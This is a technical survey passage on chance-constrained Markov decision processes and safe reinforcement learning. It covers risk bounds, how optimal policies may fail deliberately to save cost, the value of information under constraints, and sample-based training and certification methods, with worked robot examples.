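The test problem for the bounds was a queue in which the agent chooses the probability of completing a service and the probability of admitting a new customer, each from three options. The agent minimises the cost of keeping customers waiting, subject to limits of 11.30 on the service cost and 11.35 on the cost of refusing customers. The waiting cost had to stay below the reported value with probability 90%, and both limits had to hold jointly with probability 90%. The discount factor was 0.9, and each setting had 50 random instances.

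The Chebyshev version found a permitted policy in every instance, but the Hoeffding version did so in at most 3 of the 50. Varagapriya and colleagues attribute this to the ranges of the costs, which they took from the extremes of 3,000 Gaussian samples and which are therefore typically about seven standard deviations wide. With a range that wide, Hoeffding's inequality at 90% requires a margin of about 7.5 standard deviations for a single cost, compared with 3 for Chebyshev's. Hoeffding's inequality usually has the advantage that independent errors partly cancel in a sum, but this advantage is lost when the τ-dependent part of the margin is replaced with its largest value.

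Of these three, the Bernstein version came closest to the lower bound but took the longest to compute, up to 46.8 seconds for 2,000 states. The Chebyshev version took as little as 1.05 seconds for 500 states. Assuming a known Gaussian distribution gave the narrowest gap, and the gaps shrank as θ increased.

### Random transition probabilities

If the transition probabilities are random too, the same policy has a different occupancy measure under each model, and the cone constraint no longer applies. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, the process earns 1 for each move from its first state, where it stays with probability X. Its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γX), which for γ = 0.9 is about 1.8 at X = 0.5 and 5.3 at X = 0.9. Because this expression is nonlinear in X, the expected reward would not be Gaussian even if X were.

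Varagapriya and colleagues write each transition probability as its mean plus a bounded random error, and bound the effect of the errors on the total cost. They consider only stationary policies. They divide the permitted risk equally among the limits using Boole's inequality instead of a copula. With 15 limits and a joint probability of 90%, each limit must hold with probability 99.3%, and the Chebyshev margin grows to 12.2 standard deviations. On random MDPs with 250 states and 15 limits, the gap between the bounds widened as the errors or the discount factor increased. In the harder settings, the upper-bound method often found no feasible policy.

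They believe they are the first to make costs and transition probabilities random at once, but Meraklı and Küçükyavuz had already done so in 2019, for a finite list of possible models. An optimiser can then use one yes-or-no variable per model to mark whether the policy has to meet the limit in that model. With 100 equally likely models and a confidence of 90%, the policy may miss the limit in any ten, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose those ten. Percentile optimization is NP-hard in general.

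Benyamine and colleagues prove that no ordinary Bellman equation can avoid this difficulty. They consider ways of scoring a policy that depend only on the distribution of its expected reward over models, and that never give a lower score to a reward that is higher under every model. Among these, dynamic programming on the original states works only for the worst case, the best case and the average, so it does not work for a percentile. In the cleaning robot example, it fails because the value of a day on one floor depends on how much time the robot spends on the other. Benyamine and colleagues suggest enlarging the state or improving the policy directly by gradient methods.

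## How optimal policies spend the permitted risk

Every formulation so far limits how often the agent may fail, but not which episodes fail. An optimal policy therefore places failures where they reduce cost or increase reward the most, and the agent may fail deliberately. Such behaviour can be acceptable when controlling a building's temperature, but not when flying an aircraft. This is the main objection to joint chance constraints.

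### Why failed episodes can improve the score

The expected reward is an average over all episodes, safe or not:

E[reward] = P(safe) × E[reward | safe] + P(failed) × E[reward | failed].

Under a joint constraint that allows a 10% chance of failure, the slipping robot's best policy earns 5 in a safe episode and 9 in a failed one, because the robot goes fast once its survival bit is 0. The failed episodes raise the average to 5.4.

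This robot still does not slip on purpose. Deliberate failure is better than trying to succeed whenever trying adds more than λp to the cost, where λ is the penalty for a failed episode and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Schmid and colleagues called such behaviour "controversial" in 2023 and warned that when every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may favour actions that are likely to violate the constraint.

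Their simulations show milder forms of it. A vehicle that had strayed into a restricted area drove on through it instead of leaving. In the fishing example, the policy caught whatever was left once the stock was in serious danger. Penalizing every unsafe step made the vehicle leave the area quickly, but the fishing policy protected the stock only until near the end, when few steps remained to be penalized, and then collapsed the stock to increase the catch.

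More computation does not help, because the optimal policy itself is the problem. A partly trained agent may also pursue short-term rewards at the expense of its task, but further training can correct that. Schmid and colleagues concluded that the formulation suits tasks that repeatedly restart from the same state and in which a constraint no longer matters once the agent has broken it.

### Giving up half the time

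In 2026, Schmid and colleagues reduced the problem to a single choice. Giving up costs 0 and always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of safety is 25%.

If the agent tries with probability q, its safety is q/2 and its expected cost is q. The permitted value that minimizes expected cost is q = 1/2, so the agent gives up in half of all episodes, although trying every time would raise its success rate from 25% to 50%. A successful episode costs 1 under both policies, so the saving comes entirely from episodes in which the agent never tries.

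When the agent can choose between routes, it may also stop taking useful risks. Suppose a delivery robot can stay at home for free, take a long route that costs 16 and always succeeds, or take a short route that costs 10 and succeeds 60% of the time. If 60% of deliveries must succeed, always taking the short route costs 10. Staying at home 40% of the time and otherwise taking the long route costs 9.6 on average, so it is optimal under the standard formulation. If the requirement falls to 30%, the robot still takes the long route but sets out half as often, so each successful delivery still costs 16.

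### Counting only safe episodes

Schmid and colleagues' remedy is to leave failed episodes out of the cost. The optimiser chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for each possible episode, along with the policy, and solves

minimise E[w × total cost]

subject to E[w × 1(episode safe)] ≥ 1 − δ.

With w = 1 throughout, this is the standard problem. But a failed episode can only add to the cost and contributes nothing to the constraint, so its best weight is 0. In the delivery example, the short route is now better because its successful runs cost 10 instead of 16.

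Fixing w at 1 for every safe episode, though seemingly simpler, would give an agent in the middle of a high-cost episode a new incentive to crash, since crashing could erase the episode's cost. When the weights are free, the optimiser can drop a high-cost episode without making it fail.

The Lagrange multiplier λ on the constraint determines the weights. A safe episode with total cost C and weight w contributes w(C − λ) to the minimised objective, so w should be 1 if C is below λ and 0 if C is above. (The paper prints this cutoff as λ(1 − α), where α is the required safety, but the dual problem it solves gives λ.) Equivalently, a safe episode earns a reward of max(λ − C, 0) and a failed episode earns 0.

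The agent must therefore know its cost so far, which we write as C and add to the state. Let ℓ(s, a) be the cost of one step and Kₜ(s, C) the largest expected value from a state with no violation so far. Leaving out any separate cost for the final state, the recursion is

K_T(s, C) = max(λ − C, 0),

Kₜ(s, C) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Kₜ₊₁(s′, C + ℓ(s, a)),

where the sum runs over safe successors only. Bisection on λ and a mixture of two policies then work as in the exact method.

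Under these weights, a safer policy can tie with a less safe one. In the one-choice example, giving up half the time and counting every success has a weighted cost of 0.25. Always trying and giving each success a weight of 1/2 has the same weighted cost but is twice as safe. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies, but it maximises weighted safety, which is 25% for both. To separate them, it would have to maximise the true probability of safety while keeping the original constraint. They found no measurable ties in their larger simulations.

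The new objective counts only the lowest-cost safe episodes, just enough of them to meet the constraint, rather than averaging over all safe episodes. Suppose an agent must be safe in at least 50% of episodes and chooses between two perfectly safe plans, one that always costs 16 and one that costs 10 or 30 with equal probability. The agent chooses the second plan because the objective leaves out the episodes that cost 30, although the average cost rises from 16 to 20. A designer who cares about high-cost safe episodes would have to limit them separately.

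### What the robots did

Schmid and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle, using as little power as possible. At least 60% of runs had to succeed. In their first comparison, the robot following the standard policy sometimes gave up on reaching the target and otherwise took a long, safe route. Average power use in successful runs was 21.8 under this policy and 19.7 under the new one, which took the robot closer to the obstacles.

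They then compared the policies in four other environments, with 1,000 simulated runs for each. DP stands for dynamic programming and RL for reinforcement learning.

| Environment | Successful runs: standard | New, DP | New, RL | Failed runs: standard | New, DP | New, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 0.96 | 6.85 | 7.77 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 | 0.68 | 6.75 | 11.67 |
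| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 8.26 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 | 0.73 | 4.10 | 5.28 |

The exploitation is clearest in the failed runs. Under the standard policy, their average cost was below 1 because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. Under the new policy, their average cost was several times as high because the robot set out and failed on the way.

The saving on successful runs ranges from 1% in the Simple environment to 24% in Balls. The policies compared do not have exactly equal success rates, because the researchers searched for λ using hand-made rules and did not hit 60% exactly. The success rates can be calculated from the published averages for all runs, successful runs and failed runs. In Zigzag, they are about 62% for the standard policy and 57% for the new one, so some of the 5% saving there may come from extra risk. In Balls, they are 60%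 for the standard policy and 62% for the new one, so extra risk cannot explain the saving.

In Simple-Slit, the robot can take a shortcut through a narrow gap. As λ rose from 14 to 20, the new policy switched from the gap to the longer way around. Its success rate rose from 46% to 96%, and the cost of its successful runs rose from 12.41 to 16.99. Under the standard formulation, changing the required safety did not change the cost of successful runs. It changed only how many runs stayed at the start, as in the delivery example.

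Whether the new policy is better depends on who bears the consequences of failures. Counting all runs, the standard policy had a lower cost in every environment (9.84 against 12.53 in Simple). The standard policy's failures may also do less harm. The constraint counts a robot that never leaves home the same as one that hits an obstacle, but the new policy's failures come mostly from risky manoeuvres close to obstacles. A company that can make up for a missed delivery more easily than it can replace a wrecked robot should prefer the standard policy, or limit collisions and missed deliveries separately.

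Reinforcement learning did worse than dynamic programming in every environment except Simple. In the other three, its successful runs had slightly higher costs than the standard policy's, so the benefit of the new objective disappeared. In Simple-Slit, it never learned to use the gap. Schmid and colleagues suspect the cause is their training procedure, which starts from a very safe policy and then lowers λ. The learned policies were also somewhat safer than required, with success rates of about 63% to 66%, which accounts for part of their cost. Training took 91 to 132 minutes.

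### Penalties, absorbing failures and severity

A designer who wants to discourage deliberate failure might add a penalty F for each failed episode to the standard objective. As long as the constraint still binds, this doesn't change the optimal policy. The policy depends only on the total penalty on failure, so the search for the multiplier returns λ − F instead of λ. With a risk bound of 0.15, the crashing robot's multiplier is 18.89, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 8.89. Only a penalty above 18.89 makes the robot more careful. In the one-choice example, λ is 2, and any larger penalty makes the agent try every time. Once the penalty exceeds λ, it determines the risk and the bound no longer matters, so the designer has to choose the right penalty, which the chance constraint was meant to make unnecessary.

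Making failure absorbing, so that the agent can never leave the failed state, takes away whatever it could have earned after a violation. This discourages the robot from crashing, because it would lose its later rewards. In a problem stated in costs, the same step can make failure more attractive. Subtracting each of the robot's rewards from 3 gives a cost of 0 for a fast move, 2 for a slow move and 3 for each move after a crash. With a risk bound of 10%, slow-slow-fast costs 4 and fast-slow-slow costs 4.2, so the robot takes its risk last, as before. If the designer sets the cost after a crash to 0 instead, fast-slow-slow costs only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The robot now takes its risk first, because a crash lets it avoid the cost of two slow moves. With the weights of Schmid and colleagues, the cost assigned after a crash doesn't matter, because a failed episode's cost never counts.

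A limit on severity, such as a bound on conditional value-at-risk, constrains what happens after the first violation. If it is strict enough, it stops the slipping robot from racing on after a slip, but it does not stop the agent in the one-choice example from failing on purpose, because a deliberate failure there is no more severe than an accidental one.

### Can free information do harm?

An older objection from decision theory is that a chance constraint can make the value of information negative. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which this happens and perfect information is worth even less than a sample. In an ordinary decision problem, free information never lowers the best expected reward, because the agent can ignore it.

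A small example shows the same pattern. A robot can accept a job that earns 1, or decline it and earn nothing. With probability 10% the robot has a hidden fault, in which case the job still earns 1 but ends in failure. The robot may accept only if the probability of failure, given everything it knows, is at most 10%. Before deciding, it can run a free test, which we consider in two versions. The imperfect version finds half of all faults, the perfect version finds all of them, and neither gives false alarms.

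| Test | Expected reward | Failure probability | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | – |
| Imperfect | 0.95 | 5% | −0.05 |
| Perfect | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |

Without a test, the robot always accepts. If a test finds the fault, the robot must decline, and if the test finds nothing, the robot's reward still cannot exceed 1.

Pozzi, Malings and Minca, in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, explain why an observation can increase the expected loss when the agent's actions are constrained by its belief, meaning its probabilities for the possible states. For a fixed action, the expected loss is linear in the belief. Without the constraint, the smallest achievable loss is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. Since the belief after an observation equals the prior belief on average, Jensen's inequality implies that observing doesn't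 increase the expected loss. A constraint on the current belief forbids some actions at some beliefs, so the smallest achievable loss can jump and is no longer concave. The agent can't simply ignore an observation, because the action it would have taken may be forbidden at its new belief.

A jump can also make information valuable when it would otherwise be nearly worthless. Suppose the fault has a probability of 10.5%, so the robot must decline. A weak test lowers this probability to 10% nine times out of ten and raises it to 15% otherwise. The test is worth 0.9 to the robot, and it raises the failure probability from 0 to 9%.

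Such rules may discourage people from gathering information. Pozzi and colleagues describe a manager who must repair a structure whenever its estimated failure probability is too high, and who would pay to avoid an inspection. They also cite a real environmental clean-up in which the project took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. One remedy they discuss is for the regulator to charge owners for failures so that the owners' losses match society's.

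The dispute over Blau's example lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (*A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, 1975) complained that Blau had only hinted at the wider objections to their method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, 1981) broadened the criticism by comparing chance constraints with models that include the cost of correcting a bad outcome afterwards, and judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper (*Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, 1983) answered that the critics had analysed their own example wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (*Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, 1984) replied that the alleged error was beside the point.

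Jagannathan (1985) offered a more promising defence in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, which introduced a utility function under which information never has negative value. In the job example, this means subtracting a penalty for each failure. With a penalty of 5, always accepting is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the perfect test raises this to 0.9, so the test is worth 0.4. The values in the table are negative partly because they don't count the failures that the tests prevent. But LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the problem with a utility function is not equivalent to the one with a chance constraint, so it cannot refute Blau. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate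 how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

LaValle's point is correct, and the objection holds for any constraint that is reapplied to what the agent currently knows, including the limits that model predictive controllers impose at each measurement. The objection does not hold for a constraint measured from the start of the episode, as in the exact method. The robot can then ignore the test and accept every job, with a failure probability of 10% and a reward of 1, so the test's value is zero rather than negative.

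Counting risk from the start removes the penalty for learning the truth, but the optimal policy then uses its permitted risk on failures that are known in advance. To keep its reward of 1 after a perfect test, the robot must accept the job even when the test shows that it will fail.

Counting only safe episodes avoids both results in this example. If the job has a cost of 0, declining has a cost of 1, and the required safety is 90%, the fault-free episodes meet the requirement by themselves at no cost. The other 10% can then have a weight of 0, so declining the job in those episodes does not affect the objective. The safest of the optimal policies therefore runs the test, declines whenever it finds a fault, and never fails.

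## Learning chance-constrained policies from samples

The recursions in the earlier sections all use the transition probabilities. An agent that does not know them has to learn from samples. It can collect these in the real environment or, where failures would be serious, in a simulator. It needs samples to find a good policy and to show that the policy's failure probability is within the bound.

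### Counting failures

Testing even one policy takes many episodes. Suppose the risk bound is 0.1% and a designer runs n episodes without a failure. If the true risk were 0.1% or more, the probability of this would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The designer therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free episodes to be 95% confident that the policy meets the bound.

Many policies that meet the bound would not pass this test. A policy with a true risk of 0.05%, half the bound, completes 2,995 episodes without failure only about 22% of the time. Optimal policies tend to use nearly all of their permitted risk, so they need much longer tests that allow some failures. A policy with a true risk of 0.09% needs about 270,000 episodes for an even chance of passing.

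Choosing among policies by their test results weakens the evidence further. Suppose 100 policies all have a true risk of 0.2%, and the designer runs each one for 1,000 episodes. Each has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures, so about 13 or 14 of them will probably show none. The designer has to test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes.

Training is also difficult because the success-or-failure signal arrives only once per episode. If a robot crashes near the end of a 500-step run, the signal does not show which action was the mistake.

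### Worst-case transition probabilities

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi estimate the model instead of testing policies one by one. They assume a simulator that can start from any state, and they use it to draw n next states for each state-action pair. They then use the same samples to evaluate every policy. For the crashing robot, good estimates of the crash probabilities of a fast and a slow move are enough to calculate the risk of all eight schedules.

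To allow for estimation errors, their algorithm puts a confidence set around each row of the transition probabilities, meaning the distribution of the next state for one state-action pair. If P̂ is the observed distribution, the set contains every distribution p with

KL(P̂ ‖ p) ≤ [(d₀ − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/ζ)]/n.

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d₀ is the largest number of possible next states, |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, and ζ is the allowed probability that at least one set does not contain its true row. Measuring the divergence from P̂ to p lets the set include distributions that give positive probability to next states that never occurred in the samples.

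The algorithm then fills in the violation-probability table as before, except that each backup uses the distribution in the set that makes a violation most likely. If every set contains its true row, the calculated risk is never below the true risk. This holds for all policies at once, including one the algorithm chooses after seeing the data, so the chosen policy does not need a fresh test.

The next table applies these sets to the crashing robot, with ζ = 0.05 and observed frequencies that happen to equal the true ones.

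| Samples per pair | Slow move | Fast move | Slow, slow, fast | Slow, fast, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 15.1% | 17.0% | 28.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.016% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 19.99% |
| True risk | 0 | 10% | 10% | 19% |

With a risk bound of 20%, a designer with 1,000 samples per pair can approve slow-slow-fast, which earns 5. Approving slow-fast-fast, which earns 6.7, takes about 100,000 samples per pair, because its true risk is only one percentage point below the bound.

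### The sample bound

Lu and Yi prove how many samples are enough in general. For a fixed d₀, and apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the total is

|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

With probability at least 1 − ζ, the algorithm then returns a policy that satisfies the original constraint. The policy's expected reward is at most ε below that of the best policy whose failure probability in the rounded table is at most δ − ρ, where ρ is a safety margin.

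The first term is the number of samples needed to estimate rewards accurately, and is the same as in an MDP without constraints. The second is the number needed to certify safety. Halving ε or ρ quadruples the corresponding term. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ). The two terms are equal when ρ = (1 − γ)ε, which is the reward error as a share of this maximum. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.001 each contribute 10⁸ samples per state-action pair, ignoring constant factors.

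They also prove a matching lower bound. Any learner that meets the same requirements needs at least a constant times this many samples on some problems. The chance constraint therefore adds only the second term to the sample count, even though it makes planning much harder.

The theorem does not bound computing time. It assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those whose worst-case risk is within the bound. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when all transitions are known (see the section on total costs), so no efficient solver of this kind is likely to exist in general. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies.

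The battery experiment avoids the planning problem by having the algorithm choose from a set of candidate policies. The network is the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test case in power engineering. The agent charges the battery, discharges it or leaves it idle, depending on the stored energy, the time of day and the load. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and the policies it returned earned 4.452. With 5,000 samples, it found the best candidate, which earned 4.464, in all 60 trials.

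A comparison method that used the same confidence sets but limited expected cost returned no policy when given 10,000 samples or fewer. Its limit of 0.045 was so low that every policy's worst-case estimated cost exceeded it until the sets became very small. In this example, the chance constraint needed fewer samples than the expected-cost constraint, which is supposed to be easier to handle.

### The gradient of the safety probability

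Tables become too large for robots with many joints, so designers usually train neural networks instead. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π(a | s), such as the weights of a network, in the direction that improves the objective. With a joint chance constraint, the method must also estimate how the probability of safety changes with θ.

The likelihood-ratio method provides the answer. Let G be 1 if an episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The probability of a complete path is

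p(path) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …,

and the probability of safety is the sum of p(path) × G over all paths. For any positive function, ∇p = p × ∇ log p. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on θ. The gradient is therefore

∇P(safe) = E[G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The transition probabilities have dropped out, so the agent can estimate the gradient by averaging over its own episodes.

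To check the formula, suppose the crashing robot makes a single move and goes fast with probability q. The gradient of log π is 1/q for a fast move and −1/(1 − q) for a slow one. The formula gives q × 0.9/q − (1 − q)/(1 − q) = −0.1, which is the derivative of the safety probability 1 − 0.1q.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) gave an explicit gradient for probabilistic constraints in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and believed they were the first to do so. Mestres and colleagues derived a more general formula from an identity that Glynn published in 1990.

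A failed episode contributes nothing to the simple estimate, because its G is 0. If a policy fails in 99% of episodes, only one episode in a hundred changes it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the future part of G with the probability of staying safe from the next step on, given the current state and action. A second network, the critic, estimates this probability. Actions taken before a failure then also contribute. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement lowers the variance of the multiplying factor, but their theorem leaves out the ∇ log π terms.

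Subtracting a constant from G can help much more. It does not change the average, because ∇ log π averages zero in every state. The table shows the variance of four estimates for the one-move robot with q = 0.5, assuming an exact critic. All four have the correct average of −0.1.

| Factor multiplying ∇ log π | Variance |
|---|---|
| G | 3.79 |
| Critic's probability of safety | 3.61 |
| G − 1 | 0.19 |
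| Critic's probability of safety − 1 | 0.01 |

With G − 1, only failed episodes contribute to the gradient, or one in a thousand when the risk is 0.1%. Adding the critic lets every risky action contribute, even if no failure follows, but errors in the critic also cause errors in the gradient.

### Primal-dual training

The training algorithm of Chen and colleagues adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ together. It repeats three steps:

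- Simulate an episode with the current policy.
- Change θ in the direction that increases the expected reward plus λ times the probability of safety.
- Change λ by −η(G − (1 − δ)), where η is a step size, but never let it fall below 0.

With δ = 0.1, a failed episode raises λ by 0.9η and a safe one lowers it by 0.1η, so λ settles when about one episode in ten fails.

They prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies in the training run, is at least 1 − δ in the limit, and that the average reward is nearly optimal or better. The last policy may still be unsafe, because training can keep switching between two tied policies, as in the earlier searches for λ. The proof also assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal θ before each change of λ, but their experiments take a single gradient step.

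Paternain and colleagues instead limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which guarantees the joint constraint by Boole's inequality. The learner then receives a safety signal at each step, which ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can use. The limit is feasible if some policy has a failure probability of at most δ/(T + 1), where T + 1 is the number of states they count. For δ = 10% and 50 states, this probability is 0.2%.

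For their reach-avoid robot, Schmid and colleagues kept the reward at the end of the episode. They first trained from random starting points, so that many episodes began close to the target, and then trained from the true starting point. They then adjusted λ, estimating the success rate from 1,000 simulated episodes each time. At a success rate of 60%, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

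None of these methods certifies the final policy, so the policy needs a separate test. Lu and Yi include one in a second algorithm, which uses policy gradients and does not estimate the transition probabilities. After training, it runs 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² fresh episodes for each of m constraints. It accepts the policy if the observed failure rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, and otherwise returns nothing. For a single constraint with δ = ρ = 0.1% and ζ = 5%, this takes about 7.4 million episodes. The test from the start of this section could approve a policy after 3,000 episodes without a failure. Lu and Yi's test needs many more because its formula has to work for any failure rate and does not reduce the number of episodes when the rate is low.

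### Humanoid robots and drones

In all these methods, the policy may be unsafe during training. Mestres and colleagues try to keep it safe throughout. Let V be the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, so that V ≤ 0 means it is safe. At each update, their algorithm starts from the change that would most improve the reward and finds the closest change ξ that satisfies

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

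where α and β are positive constants. It then changes θ by hξ, where h is the step size. If the estimates are exact and h is small enough, V after the update is at most 1 − αh times its previous value. With αh = 0.1, a policy that exceeds its limit by five percentage points must reduce the excess to at most 4.5 points. A policy five points inside its limit must stay at least 4.5 points inside.

They prove that if each update uses estimates from N simulated episodes, a policy that starts out safe is likely to remain within a small error of the limit. The error shrinks as N grows, except for the part due to biased estimates. But the required N grows with the number of parameters. If each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1, a network with 100,000 parameters requires an N of about 40 billion to keep the chance of a sampling error above 0.01 to 0.1% at each update. The experiments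 used 2,048 to 8,192 parallel simulations of 24 to 32 steps per update, which they acknowledge does not meet this condition.

The experiments also replaced the probability of failure with a discounted cumulative cost, because the once-per-episode signal tended to stall learning. The cost rises as the robot approaches the edge of its safe set, which warns the agent before it fails. For the humanoid's settings (δ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and 500 steps per episode), the discounted guarantee from the section on expected costs gives an upper bound of about 3 on the failure probability. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, so the evidence for safety has to come from the simulations.

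Using this method, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk while keeping its body upright and at least 0.67 metres high. It violated these limits in far fewer episodes than with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method without constraints, and eventually earned a similar reward. In a squatting task, the method was safer than two existing algorithms for constrained problems. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was set correctly, but the correct value depended on the task. The paper plots violation rates during training, averaged over five runs, but does not list final values.

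The researchers then transferred the policies to real robots without further training. A Crazyflie drone avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations show that the transfer works but do not measure a failure rate. Training took 500 to 800 million simulated steps, or roughly a million episodes, which would be impractical on real hardware.

### Mixing policies trained at different limits

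Designers can also train policies with existing algorithms for expected-cost constraints and then mix them. Shen and colleagues train one policy at each of several cost limits, then use a linear program to find the best mixture that meets the required limit. The mixture needs at most two of the policies, for the same reason as in the exact method.

Mixing policies helps only where the reward curve is convex, meaning that the reward rises increasingly fast as the limit is relaxed. A policy in the middle of a convex stretch earns less than a mixture of the policies at its ends, as the middle action did in the earlier choice between cautious, middle and bold.

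They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to goals among hazards. They used four existing algorithms and two tasks, with ten cost limits between 40 and 180 for the main algorithms. In the main results, mixing raised the reward in the intervals where the curve was convex and made no difference elsewhere, as their theory predicts.

The policy they ran differs slightly from the one in the theory. The linear program assumes that the agent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, but their implementation draws again at every step. Suppose the crashing robot mixes slow-slow-slow and fast-fast-fast equally. If it draws once, it fails in 13.55% of episodes and earns 5.57 on average. If it draws before every move, it fails in 14.26% and earns 5.71. A risk bound of 14% would permit only the first version. The difference can be much larger when the two policies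 pass an obstacle on opposite sides, because switching between them at every step may steer the robot into it.

To check that mixing did not increase the risk of collisions, they counted how often a collision occurred in windows of 3, 10 or 30 consecutive steps. They used only 25 trajectories and note that the resulting curves are unstable. Windows from the same trajectory are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent windows would provide.

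Their Theorem 8 is meant to guarantee safety when training uses N samples. It gives a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2N(αₛ − α̃ₛ)²(1 − γ)²)

that the updated policy is safe, where αₛ − α̃ₛ is the amount by which the designer tightens the limit. With the safety discount factor of 0.995 from their experiments and a tightening of 0.01, a 95% guarantee needs about 600 million samples for a single update. The proof also has a gap. It bounds the probability that one fixed unsafe policy looks safe in the samples, then applies this bound to a policy that the algorithm chose using the same samples. As with the 100 policies at the start of this section, the chosen policy may simply have been lucky.
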